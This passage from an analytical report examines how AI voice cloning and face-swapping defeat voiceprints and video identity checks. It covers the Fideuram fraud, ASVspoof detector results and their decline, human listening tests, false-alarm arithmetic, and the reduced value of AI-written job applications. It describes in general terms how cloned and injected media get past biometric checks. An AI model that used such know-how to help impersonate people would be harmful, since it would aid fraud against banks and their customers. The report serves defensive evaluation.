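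On 22 July 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that it was "a crazy thing" for banks to still accept voiceprints. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, and he warned of an imminent fraud crisis (Associated Press, *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’*, 2025). Altman knows the technology well, but he also co-founded a company that sells a rival way to prove that someone is human, using iris scans. The remarks quoted by the Associated Press included no error rates.

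In the same month, NIST finished a standard, SP 800-63B-4, that is stronger evidence that experts had given up on voiceprints. It states that biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used", the wording NIST reserves for absolute prohibitions. The standard governs online services of the US federal government, so private banks and foreign agencies may ignore it. After Altman's speech, American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reported that banks were reconsidering how much to rely on biometrics.

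Several large institutions were still offering voiceprints on their websites in 2026:

- Chase makes its system available to "most customers", according to Chase's *Security as unique as your voice*.
- The US investment firm Fidelity offers to enrol customers when they call, and assures them that a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated".
- Another investment firm, Charles Schwab, invites callers to use a spoken phrase in Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service*, though it may also ask for a PIN before riskier transactions.
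- Centrelink callers can still enrol, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*.
- The Australian Taxation Office still publishes a privacy notice explaining how to replace or delete a voiceprint.

The web pages of Chase, Fidelity and Schwab all name security questions as a fallback when the voice check doesn't work. A fraudster whose cloned voice fails may therefore face security questions, which NIST rejected eight years before it rejected voiceprints. These pages are imperfect evidence of current practice, and Schwab's includes a video transcript from 2014. Companies that offer voiceprints also may not rely on them alone.

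### What the cloned voice did at Fideuram

The theft of about €95 million from Fideuram, described earlier, is the largest loss in this record to involve a cloned voice. The voice deceived a person, so the case doesn't belong in the history of voiceprint systems. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which follows the original report in Corriere della Sera, the chairman knew the lawyer the caller impersonated and recognised his voice. This makes the case more worrying than the listening tests, most of which measured how well people judge strangers' voices.

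The voice was one part of a larger deception. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), published by a small news site, gives a more detailed account, citing a seizure order from a Milan court. The first message was supposedly from the parent company's chief executive. The chairman didn't recognise the number, but the message's familiar tone and references persuaded him. The false lawyer had him sign a confidentiality agreement, then sent a power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper. Meanwhile, the bank's head of finance received a false message telling him to expect an urgent and confidential request from the chairman, so when the real request arrived, it seemed to confirm what he had already heard.

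The head of finance and the chairman each thought they had independent confirmation, but the fraudsters had supplied all of it. Eleven transfers left the bank between 23 and 25 February. A Portuguese bank that had received some of the money then reported the payments as suspicious, Williams writes, and Fideuram's internal checks exposed the fraud. Estimates of the amount still missing range from €36 million to €39.5 million.

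These accounts don't establish whether the fraud would have worked without the cloned voice. The evidence that AI produced the voice comes from press reports, including Reuters reporting based on unnamed sources, and both Fideuram and its parent company declined to comment. Similar frauds succeeded before voice cloning was cheap. il Giornale lists several at Italian companies, including one that cost the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million, and treats the cloned voice as the new element at Fideuram. At most, the evidence supports the claim that a familiar voice strengthened a story the chairman had already begun to believe.

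Milan prosecutors are also investigating frauds at two other banks in which cloned voices played a central part, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). One involved about €24 million and the other about €2 million. Investigators have not so far linked the three cases.

### Remote face and video checks

In March 2014 Germany's financial regulator allowed banks to identify new customers by video call, with an employee inspecting the customer's face and identity card. Other systems use software to compare the face with a stored photograph. Large losses began before most people had heard that these checks could be fooled. In 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai described a scheme that had run since 2018, in which two people used manipulated facial images to get past a government identity check and issue false tax invoices worth about $76 million.

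In August 2022 a researcher from the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of security experts, showed that several video identification services would accept a false identity. The agency that runs Germany's digital health network told health insurers to stop using them immediately. The order didn't apply to banks, so people could still open an account with a video check, though they could no longer use one to access their medical records.

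The best-known loss occurred in early 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after an ordinary video call with what looked like senior colleagues. As at Fideuram, the fraudsters deceived a person, and no automatic face check was involved.

NIST has treated faces more leniently than voices. It still lets services compare faces if their software also checks for presentation attacks and the user proves possession of a physical device, such as a registered phone. The next section covers how well that software detects these attacks.

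### The intervals

The table gives the earliest well-documented date for each stage, though some dates are debatable. For example, voiceprints failed against a human mimic in 2017 and against a synthetic voice in 2023. No standards body ever withdrew CAPTCHAs, so the table uses Google's decision about distorted text in place of an official withdrawal.

| Factor | Adoption | First public failure | Cheap means of attack | Large loss | Official action | Adoption to failure | Failure to action |
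|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 1906 | 2005 | Online records, by 2005 | 2015: over 700,000 US taxpayers affected | 2017: NIST stops recognising them | 99 years | 12 years |
| Text-message codes | About 2005 | 2010 | Phone malware, 2010 | 2012: about €36 million | 2017: NIST restricts them | About 5 years | 7 years |
| CAPTCHAs | 1997 | 2003 | Paid human solvers, by 2010 | No reliable total | 2014: Google moves away from distorted text | 6 years | 11 years |
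| Voiceprints | 2013 | 2017 | Free voice cloning, 2023 | No public total for automatic systems | 2025: NIST bans them | 4 years | 8 years |
| Remote face or video checks | 2014 | 2021 | Free live face-swapping software, 2021 | 2021: false invoices worth about $76 million | 2022: German health insurers stop | 7 years | 1 year |

The median time from adoption to first public failure is 6 years, and the median time from that failure to official action is 8. Dating the voiceprint failure from 2023 instead of 2017 makes both medians 7. An institution that waits for a standards body to withdraw a signal will therefore probably rely on it for several years after outsiders have beaten it.

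Five cases are too few to support much more precision than that. Counting from adoption is misleading when the environment changes later, as with the 99 years for knowledge questions. These questions worked for decades while people could look up very little about one another, but lasted only a few years once records went online. It would make more sense to count from the arrival of the technology that supplies the scarce resource, although that date is harder to determine.

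The causes also differ. Knowledge questions failed because data breaches and public records exposed the answers. Text-message codes failed because attackers could intercept the messages or get phone companies to transfer a victim's number too easily. These two cases are evidence of how slowly institutions respond, but they provide little evidence of how quickly AI improves.

AI did defeat distorted text, although attackers could already pay people small sums to read it. Voiceprints failed only partly because of AI. HSBC's system had a procedural fault that let the twin keep trying, and the 2023 tests needed a birth date or customer number as well as a synthetic voice. Vice points out that birth dates are easy to obtain because of past data breaches. A bank that relies on both the voice and the birth date may therefore have neither protection, since AI can imitate the voice and the birth date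 may already have leaked.

### Why passwords and keys have lasted

Passwords are older than most of the factors in the table, and people have long complained about them. Criminals steal millions of them, and NIST states that they do not resist phishing, in which a fake website tricks the user into entering a password. Yet the NIST standard that bans voice comparison still permits passwords, with a minimum of 15 characters when a password is the account's only protection.

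One reason is that an institution can replace a stolen password, and NIST requires it to force a change when there is evidence of theft. Vladimiro Sassone, a security researcher at the University of Southampton, told the BBC in 2017 that customers could not change their voice, face or fingerprint in the same way after criminals had copied it. A breach may therefore make a voiceprint permanently unreliable, rather than for the few days it takes to replace a password.

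Another reason is that a password must match exactly, so someone who guesses nine characters of a ten-character password is rejected just like someone who guesses none. Nobody speaks a sentence the same way twice, so a biometric system has to accept some variation, and a better imitation comes closer to the threshold for acceptance.

A six-digit code has a million possible values and NIST allows at most 100 consecutive wrong guesses, so an attacker guessing at random has about 1 chance in 10,000. NIST sets the same limit on how often a biometric system may accept an impostor who makes no effort to imitate the user. An impostor's chance of passing the biometric check rises as imitation improves, while the chance of guessing a random code stays the same however capable the attacker is.

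Defenders can also make secrets harder to attack without asking much more of honest users. Websites store passwords in a scrambled form, so testing each guess takes computing work, and NIST advises increasing that work as computers get faster. NIST also sets a minimum strength of 112 bits for cryptographic keys, or roughly 5 × 10³³ possibilities, and a stronger key adds almost no work for its owner. When a user logs in with a key, the service sends a new random challenge each time, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded reply.

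CAPTCHA designers could distort the letters further, but that also defeated people, and by 2023 programs could handle more distortion than people could. Any test of ordinary human skill has this limit, because it can't be harder than ordinary people can manage. The same limit applies to asking a caller to sound natural or a manager to write a thoughtful memo.

Keys and passwords remain in use partly because institutions pair them with other checks and accept a steady level of theft. The history of knowledge questions shows that long use alone is poor evidence that a check works.

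### What the record leaves out

The table includes only factors that failed, which biases any estimate drawn from it. Suppose institutions adopted 20 types of check in the same decade, and 5 failed publicly after a median of 6 years. Someone who studied only those 5 would conclude that checks last about 6 years, even though the other 15 were still working. To estimate a failure rate, a forecaster needs a list compiled when the checks were adopted, including unremarkable ones such as calling back on a known number.

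News reports are also biased toward successful attacks, because a reporter who failed to break into an account would probably have had no story to publish. Vice tested one bank, and its reporter got in only after several rejections. The published tests therefore can't show what share of banks or attempts were vulnerable.

Other omissions make checks look safer than they are. Fideuram lost its money in February 2026, and its chairman resigned in March for what the bank called personal reasons. Corriere della Sera first reported the fraud in late September. A smaller bank might have kept such a loss quiet for longer, so the table's dates for first losses are probably too late.

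Voiceprint fraud is especially easy to miss because when a synthetic voice passes, the system records a successful match, just as it would for the real customer. The bank may discover the error only if the customer complains, and even then it may blame a stolen password or a careless relative. Lloyds' 2023 statement that it had seen no such fraud was therefore weak evidence that none had happened.

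## Measuring how well voices and faces can still be verified

To measure how well a check works today, testers collect genuine samples and fakes, keep a list of which is which, and count how often the check gets them wrong. Past failures show how long institutions keep using a weak check but not how well a check works now, and counts of known frauds miss the many that go unnoticed. Test results depend heavily on which samples the testers collect, as researchers who study fake speech have found repeatedly since 2015.

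### How an anti-spoofing challenge works

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech. Entrants write a program that gives each recording a score, which should be high for genuine ("bona fide") speech and low for fake ("spoofed") speech. Most of the fakes come from text-to-speech systems, which read text aloud in a chosen voice, or from voice conversion systems, which make one person's speech sound like another's. Some editions also include replayed recordings of the real speaker.

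The organisers divide the recordings into three parts. Entrants train their programs on the first part and adjust them on the second. The organisers withhold the answers to the third part and make most of its fakes with systems not used in the other two. Otherwise, a program could do well by learning the quirks of a few systems. In *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019), entrants could train on fakes from six systems, and 11 of the 13 systems in the final test were new.

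The fifth edition, which Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe in *ASVspoof 5*, was much harder. Earlier editions mostly used about 100 speakers recorded in a soundproof room, while ASVspoof 5 drew on a collection of more than 4,000 speakers recorded with varied equipment. The people who made the fakes could test them on practice detectors and improve them, as a determined attacker might. The final test had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, from 16 attacks that did not appear in the training data. The organisers also compressed many of the recordings as telephone networks and websites do. However, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) points out that the attack methods are partly undisclosed, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

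Entrants could compete under two sets of rules. In the closed condition, they could train only on the organisers' data, which put everyone on equal terms. In the open condition, they could add outside data and build on existing large speech models, as long as none of this overlapped with the test data. Systems built under the open condition are closer to what a company would sell.

### Scoring mistakes by their cost

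The equal error rate gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, so ASVspoof 5 ranked entries by a detection cost function instead. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs 10 times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. There are then 19 genuine recordings for every fake, and a mistake on each of them counts a tenth as much, so the weight on genuine rejections is 19 ÷ 10, or 1.9:

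cost = 1.9 × share of genuine speech rejected + share of fakes accepted

Accepting everything, which is equivalent to having no detector, scores 1, so under these assumptions a detector is worth having only if it scores lower. The best open entry had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.59%, and using that rate for both types of error gives a score of about 0.075.

That cost assumes someone picks the best threshold after seeing which recordings are fake. ASVspoof 5 also calculated an actual cost, using a threshold fixed in advance from the assumed costs and the assumed share of fakes. The winning open entry had an actual cost of 1.0, no better than having no detector. The fixed threshold was meant for log-likelihood ratios, but the entry's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so every recording passed, including the fakes. Wang and colleagues encouraged but did not require entrants to calibrate their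 scores so that they could be read as likelihood ratios. The third-placed closed entry had calibrated its scores, and its cost was 0.298 by either measure.

Calibrating a detector after training has had mixed success. In *WeDefense* (2026), a correction learned from ASVspoof 5's practice data cut one detector's actual detection cost in the final test from 0.417 to 0.224, still well above the 0.047 it achieved on the practice data.

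### Results by edition

The first edition, in 2015, covered synthetic and converted speech, and the second, in 2017, covered replayed recordings (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *ASVspoof 2021*, 2022). The table gives the lowest EER in the main parts of the later editions. The 2021 figures come from the organisers' first report on that year's results, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021).

| Edition | What entrants had to detect | Lowest EER |
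|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Synthetic and converted speech, clean recordings | 0.22% |
| 2019 | Replay, simulated on a computer | 0.39% |
| 2021 | Synthetic and converted speech sent over phone and internet lines | 1.32% |
| 2021 | Replay in real rooms | 24.25% |
| 2021 | Synthetic and converted speech in compressed files | 15.64% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Newer fakes, closed condition | 8.61% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Newer fakes, open condition | 2.59% |

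Each edition changed the fakes, the genuine recordings and the rules, so the table can't show whether detection improved overall. But it does show how much scores depend on test conditions. Entrants in 2021 trained on simulated replay, and the best of them did 60 times worse in real rooms than the 2019 winner did on simulations.

In the 2021 test on compressed files, some programs also fitted a small sample of the data too closely. For six weeks, entrants could submit up to three times a day and see their scores on that sample. The best error rate on it fell from 11.6% to 0.10%, but the best in the final evaluation was 15.6%.

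Liu and colleagues traced much of this error to unfamiliar genuine speech. The winning program's error rate was 0.60% when it had to tell new fakes from genuine speech in the 2019 collection, but 23.39% when the genuine speech came from a different collection. The program had apparently learned the characteristics of one set of real recordings and flagged other real recordings as fake. A bank using such a program would mostly notice honest customers being flagged.

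Programs could also score well on the 2019 collection partly by measuring silence, because genuine recordings had long pauses at the beginning and end that text-to-speech systems left out. When Liu and colleagues removed the silent parts, the leading programs did substantially worse. Some of the very low error rates of 2019 are therefore not evidence that a program could distinguish human voices from synthetic ones.

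### What happened to one detector

Running one unchanged detector on successive collections measures decay better than comparing each year's winners. The best-documented case is AASIST, a small program that looks for traces of synthesis across frequencies and over time. In *AASIST*, Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021) reported an average EER of 1.13% on the 2019 data across three training runs, and 0.83% in the best run. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) ran the published version, trained only on 2019 data, on later collections.

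Podonos, a company that runs a public ranking of detectors, has more recent results. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces Podonos's October 2026 scores, including one for a copy of AASIST trained on the 2019 data.

| Test of AASIST trained on 2019 data | What had changed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Nothing | 0.82% |
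| ASVspoof 2021, phone and internet lines | Transmission | 11.46% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed files | Over 100 attacks, compression, new speakers | 21.07% |
| ASVspoof 5 | Newer attacks, everyday recordings | 35.53% |
| Clips of public figures from social media | Fakes already in circulation | 43.00% |
| Podonos, October 2026 | Current voice-cloning systems | 52% |

The last figure is the share of clips AASIST misclassified in a test where half were fake. The other figures are EERs. With about seven years of progress in voice generation, a detector that was nearly perfect on its own test became no better than chance.

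Better fakes explain only part of the fall in detector accuracy. The first 2021 test used the same 13 attack systems as the 2019 test but sent the recordings over telephone and internet lines, so the rise in error rate from 0.82% to 11.46% came mainly from transmission. ASVspoof 5 also trimmed the silence from the ends of its test recordings, which would have hurt any detector that relied on that silence.

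Retraining AASIST recovered little accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained it on ASVspoof 5 data to give entrants a baseline, and its EER in the final test was still 29.12%. The best open entries did much better, mostly by building on large speech models already trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech. An institution that relies on a detector therefore needs to know whether its supplier can replace the detector's design as well as update its training data.

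### The best detectors in 2026

Commercial detectors have since become much better at detecting the 2024 fakes. In 2025, Dowerah and colleagues reported EERs on ASVspoof 5 of 9.92% for a detector from the company Whispeak and 16.29% for one from Resemble AI. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Dowerah and colleagues' public leaderboard listed newer versions at 0.71% and 0.45%. Neural Defend, the vendor where Selvarajan and colleagues work, reported an EER of 0.14% for its own product. At its normal setting, the product missed 302 of the 542,086 fakes and flagged 219 of the 138,688 genuine recordings as fake.

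That error rate is about one-eighteenth of the best challenge entry's, but the challenge was a harder test. Entrants in 2024 had one attempt at a final test whose answers were secret. By 2026, anyone could download the recordings and the answers. Selvarajan and colleagues write that they did not tune the product for any particular collection, but they do not say what data they trained it on, so it may have learned from other fakes from the systems used to make the test's fakes.

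The same report includes less flattering results, which say more about where the product might fail:

- On fakes collected from social media, the EER was 11.05%.
- In another collection, the product caught 99.84% of fakes in their original form, but only 58% after someone had played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again.
- When an editing program had replaced a single word in a real sentence, the product caught between 31% and 37% of the altered recordings.
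- It wrongly flagged 22% of genuine Polish speech in one collection.

In the weakest areas, most of the missed fakes scored as clearly genuine, so a stricter threshold would catch few of them and turn away more honest callers.

Other vendors' detectors also do well on public collections of recordings. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports that a commercial detector of the same name classified 98.5% of recordings correctly across 14 such collections. These results make it hard to argue that fake speech is undetectable in principle, but they don't show whether a detector bought today will catch next year's fakes.

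### Tests on newer fakes

A new voice generator may not leave the traces that a detector has learned to find. Many recent generators build speech with neural codecs, which compress sound into a short code and then reconstruct it. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) tested two detectors that had equal error rates (EERs) of 8% to 9% on the ASVspoof 5 benchmark. On two sets of codec-based fakes, their EERs were between 31% and 45%. Training the same designs only on codec-based fakes lowered those rates to between 10% and 22% but raised their EERs on ASVspoof 5 above 50%.

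The paper also warns that a detector tuned to codec traces may flag genuine speech that has passed through the same codecs. If telephone and meeting software widely adopted neural codecs, real calls and fakes would share many traces, and detection could get worse even if the fakes did not improve.

Podonos offers the most current comparison of detectors for AI-generated voices. Its test has 4,524 short English clips, half of them made by about 25 recent voice generators. Podonos keeps the answers and the full list of generators private, so vendors can't easily prepare for the test. In October 2026, the results for commercial detectors varied widely. Neural Defend's product made three mistakes, and the long-established voice-security company Pindrop scored 95%. A detector from Hive missed 31% of the fakes, and one from Reality Defender flagged 54% of the genuine clips.

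Keeping the answers private doesn't remove all doubt about the top scores. The genuine clips come from well-known public collections, which vendors may have used in training. Vendors run their own products, send in the results, and see their scores before deciding whether to publish them. Podonos has prepared versions of the test that imitate telephone lines, the condition that matters most to a bank, but had not published any results for them by the end of October.

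### Sounding human and sounding like the right person

Two separate checks can protect a telephone line. Speaker verification, the method behind voiceprints, tests whether the voice matches the customer's. Spoofing detection tests whether the speech is fake, regardless of whose voice it resembles. The table shows the results a perfect version of each would give.

| What reaches the bank | Does the voice match the customer? | Is it spoofed? |
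|---|---|---|
| The customer, speaking live | Yes | No |
| Someone else, speaking normally | No | No |
| A good clone of the customer | Yes | Yes |
| An AI voice resembling nobody in particular | No | Yes |
| A recording of the customer | Yes | Yes, although the voice is real |

A fake voice can fool a speaker verification system but be easy for a spoofing detector to catch, or the reverse. Todisco and colleagues ran the 2019 fakes against a speaker verification system whose EER was 2.48% without attacks. One attack raised the EER to almost 65%, yet spoofing detectors caught it easily. Another raised it only to 3.92%, because its voices did not match their targets well, but was the hardest to detect as fake. An institution that tests only one of these checks could badly misjudge its risk.

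In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a speaker verification system against cloned voices of 50 Mandarin speakers. They made the clones with three free programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They set the system to accept the wrong person once in 10,000 attempts, the limit NIST sets for biometric systems. The clones passed 43%, 56% or 83% of the time, depending on the program. If the system accepted 95% of genuine customers, they would be only 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely to pass as the clones. By comparison, the likelihood ratio calculated earlier for impostors who make no effort was 9,500.

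Their spoofing detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from the programs it had trained on and 24.84% on fakes from eight other programs. If an institution used both checks and their errors were unrelated, between 11% and 21% of clones from unfamiliar programs would get past both, and about a quarter of genuine callers would fail the detector.

Hong and colleagues call the verification system commercial in their abstract, but they trained it themselves from a published design. The second detection test had only 326 clips, and many came from demonstrations, where developers tend to show their best work. The eight "unseen" systems date from about 2022 to 2024, so they were no longer new by 2026. The study is good evidence that a strict threshold against ordinary impostors gives little protection against clones, but weaker evidence about how often any particular bank's system would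 fail.

### Faces and video

Face and video detectors have had similar trouble with unfamiliar material. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook ran until 2020, the best program on the public test videos classified about 83% of them correctly. The winner classified 65% of a hidden set correctly. Fakes and detectors have both changed too much since then for these figures to reflect current accuracy.

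Identity checks use a narrower test, which looks for presentation attacks such as masks and photographs. In 2023 NIST tested 82 programs from 45 developers on nine kinds of attack. Some programs caught two or three kinds well, but none caught them all. The US Department of Homeland Security has also tested remote identity checks and found wide differences between products. A buyer therefore needs results for the particular product and attack, since a product with a good average can still miss one kind of mask nearly every time.

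In an injection attack, software feeds fake video directly into a call. A program that looks for mask edges or screen glare may miss it. Those signs come from presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a mask, photograph or screen. NIST's recommended limit of 7% on fakes that pass applies only to presentation attacks, so a manager who wants to know whether video approval is still safe should ask for a separate test of injected video on the meeting software the company uses.

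### How well people do

Many approvals depend on a person listening or watching without a detector. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game. Players could hear each clip as often as they liked before deciding whether it was real or fake, and then learned the answer. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, which came from 138 systems, and 64.1% of the real clips.

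A judgment of "real" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 (64.1% divided by 28.8%). Players caught only 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, so the ratio for those fakes was about 1.7, as it was in Barrington and colleagues' test.

Both results concern whether a voice sounds human. When listeners in the tests described earlier judged whether a voice belonged to a particular person, the ratio against clones was only about 1.2. An officer therefore learns very little from feeling certain that a voice is the director's, and only slightly more from thinking that it sounds like a real person.

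Practice and expertise help a little. Players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, then stopped improving. People who rated themselves as computer experts did about 4 percentage points better than everyone else. A short training course would probably not make staff reliable detectors.

Players of a similar game in 2021 correctly identified 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. However, the later game took its real clips from different collections, two of which didn't exist in 2021, and some real recordings may sound odder than others. Players also chose to take part, and the game showed them difficult fakes more often than easy ones. The fall in trust is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that listeners make many mistakes.

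The game did not record how sure players felt. Confidence matters almost as much as accuracy for oversight, because an officer who feels certain about a voice will release the money instead of calling back to check. Players also knew that about half the clips were fake, whereas an officer normally expects nearly every call to be genuine and hears a believable story from the fraudster. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that tests without this everyday context systematically overestimate how well people detect fakes.

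People are no better at spotting fake pictures. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, which found 55.5% accuracy across all kinds of fake media and 62% on audio. They also cite an experiment with 15,016 people in which viewers spotted fake videos about as well as software did, but it dates from 2022.

### What an alarm means when fakes are rare

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms if nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is fake, and a detector misclassifies 0.14% of both fake and genuine calls, matching Neural Defend's result. In a million calls there are 100 fakes, and the detector catches nearly all of them. It also flags about 1,400 of the 999,900 genuine calls, so only about 1 in 15 flagged calls is fake.

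The table repeats the calculation for the best open entry in ASVspoof 5 and for Hong and colleagues' detector on unfamiliar fakes.

| Error rate both ways | Fakes caught, out of 100 | Genuine calls flagged, out of 999,900 | Alarms for each real fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 99.9 | 1,400 | 15 |
| 2.59% | 97 | 25,900 | 267 |
| 24.84% | 75 | 248,400 | 3,300 |

An alarm from the best detector is still strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 713 in favour of a fake. But the odds before the alarm are 9,999 to 1 against a fake, so most alarms are false. If 1 call in 100 were fake, about 88% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

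Whether 14 false alarms are worth one caught fake depends on how much harm each mistake does. ASVspoof 5 assumes that a missed fake is 10 times as harmful as a rejected genuine call. Under that assumption, this detector would do more harm than good when 1 call in 10,000 is fake, because it would inconvenience 14 honest callers to prevent harm equal to inconveniencing 10. The trade-off is very different for large payments, where a missed fake can cost millions and a false alarm may cause a ten-minute delay. That holds only if the alarm leads to a further check rather than a refusal, and if staff still take the alarm seriously after a long run of false ones.

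### Reading the results for a forecast

The closest available evidence of how a detector will do on future fakes is how it did on fakes that appeared after its developers stopped training it. Testers should therefore record each generator's release date and report results in date order. A single score for a mixed collection may hide a steady decline, because old and easy fakes raise the average. It can also hide differences between attacks. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate (EER) of 3.60% for its detector on ASVspoof 5 as a whole, but rates from 0.48% to 7.74% on individual attacks.

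The results also need to be weighted by how often attackers use each generator. The software that Müller and Choong ran alongside their human players caught about 84% of fakes from one recent family of generators and over 99% from several others. In a test with equal numbers of fakes from the recent family and one of the others, it would miss about 9%. If four-fifths of real attacks came from the recent family, it would miss about 13%. The recent family includes many of the free cloning programs, so the higher figure is probably closer to what a bank would face. Few institutions know which tools their attackers use, so a cautious one could plan for the common tool whose fakes are hardest to detect.

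Tests should use the same threshold and the same telephone line as the real check. Hong and colleagues found that background noise raised their detector's equal error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, and that training on noisy speech lowered it to 2.55%. Results should also include recordings for which a detector returns no verdict. Reality Defender's product returned no verdict on 17% of the Podonos clips, including all those under 1.5 seconds, and the ranking left these out of its accuracy score.

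Small tests can't support claims about rare errors. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 genuine calls, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a test needs about 30,000 genuine calls with no false alarms.

Results that vendors produce themselves deserve less weight. Podonos itself ran three of the commercial products in its ranking, and their median accuracy was 83.5%. Vendors ran the other 15 entries themselves, and the median was 98.2%. The three may have been weaker products, but vendors could also keep poor scores private. Repeated attempts at the same test are another reason for doubt, as the jump from 0.10% to 15.6% in 2021 showed. The lowest error rate in the Podonos ranking fell from 1.95% to 0.07% between May and October 2026, and testing on new clips would show how much of that improvement was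 real.

An institution can avoid several of these problems by running its own small test. Selvarajan and colleagues advise customers to set thresholds with recordings from their own devices, networks and languages. A company could send consenting employees' real and cloned voices through its actual approval line every few months, adding newly released generators each time and keeping the old ones for comparison. After a year or two, it would have a record of how often fakes passed at each date, which it could use to estimate how long the check will remain reliable.

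## Writing as evidence of authorship, effort and understanding

A company can test its telephone line with cloned voices because each recording is either genuine or fake. Written work is harder to test because readers infer three things from it. The officer who reads the finance director's memo infers that the director wrote it, put some effort into it, and understands the deal.

Any one of authorship, effort and understanding can be missing when the other two are present. A director who studies the contract all morning and then has an AI system draft the memo understands the deal but put little effort into the writing. A forger might work hard on a memo and understand the deal very well, but the person named as its author didn't write it. An institution therefore needs to know which of the three its decision depends on.

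Written evidence of authorship, effort and understanding can also become unreliable at different times. By the middle of 2023, application letters on one job site had lost much of their value as evidence of effort. In early 2025, practised readers could still recognise AI-written articles almost perfectly. By 2026, the organisers of a leading computer science conference worried that authors might not understand their own papers.

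### Effort

The best evidence on effort comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short online jobs and freelancers apply with a letter and an asking price. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a letter tailored to the job, and employers can't see who used it.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's distinctive words matched the job description. Before the AI letter-writing button was introduced, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another was about 17% more likely to win the job. Using the button raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to it most helped workers who had previously sent generic letters.

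Employers soon gave tailoring less weight. Before hiring anyone, they often send promising applicants private messages, known as callbacks. Over the five months after the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks was 51.8% lower than before, and the drop was visible in the first month. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site (51%) than among those who hadn't (28.5%). The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past work and reviews, rose by 22%.

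The correlation also fell by 35.8% for letters written without the button. Some of those applicants may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't tell who had, so people who still wrote every letter themselves probably got less credit for it.

These figures compare the market before and after the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks before it, so the button may not explain the whole fall. Tailoring lost about half its value as a signal to employers. It had been useful on average, but even before the launch it explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks, so it predicted little about any single application.

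*Making Talk Cheap* covers the same site over a longer period, from 2021 to 2024, and helps explain why employers lost interest. Its economists had a language model grade letters for coding jobs on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had understood the task. Criteria about the specific job counted double, and a letter scored zero on those criteria if it was copied almost word for word from the same worker's other applications. The economists also estimated effort from the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

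In that earlier period, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for about $26 less, when the average asking price was about $149. By 2024 the same improvement was worth about $15. Higher scores also used to predict that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, but by 2024 they no longer did. Time spent on the application still predicted good work almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer see that effort in the letter.

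The letters' scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, probably because some applicants used AI and others didn't. Letters written with the button averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Employers could still tell a well-tailored letter from a poor one, but the difference may have mainly reflected who had used the button. Similarly, if the reports a manager receives still vary in quality, that doesn't show that the better ones were written with more care.

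*Making Talk Cheap* also simulates a market in which letters carry no information. The simulation depends on an economic model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, whereas Cui and colleagues observed what happened in the months after its launch.

| Outcome | Observed by Cui and colleagues in 2023 | Simulated in *Making Talk Cheap* |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs filled | No clear change | 1.5% fewer |
| Wages | No clear change | 5% lower on average |
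| Ablest fifth of workers | Not measured | Hired 19% less often |
| Least able fifth of workers | Not measured | Hired 14% more often |

The two columns are compatible. The simulation removes the signal completely, while real employers still had part of it and could also use reputation. The number of jobs filled can stay the same while different people get them. In the model, more able workers tended to need higher pay, so they got fewer jobs once employers had little to compare except price. Reputation and other visible traits explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, which suggests that employers who switched to reputation had a poor substitute. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that workers completed. If employers chose worse workers in 2023, the harm was too small or too slow to show up in that figure.

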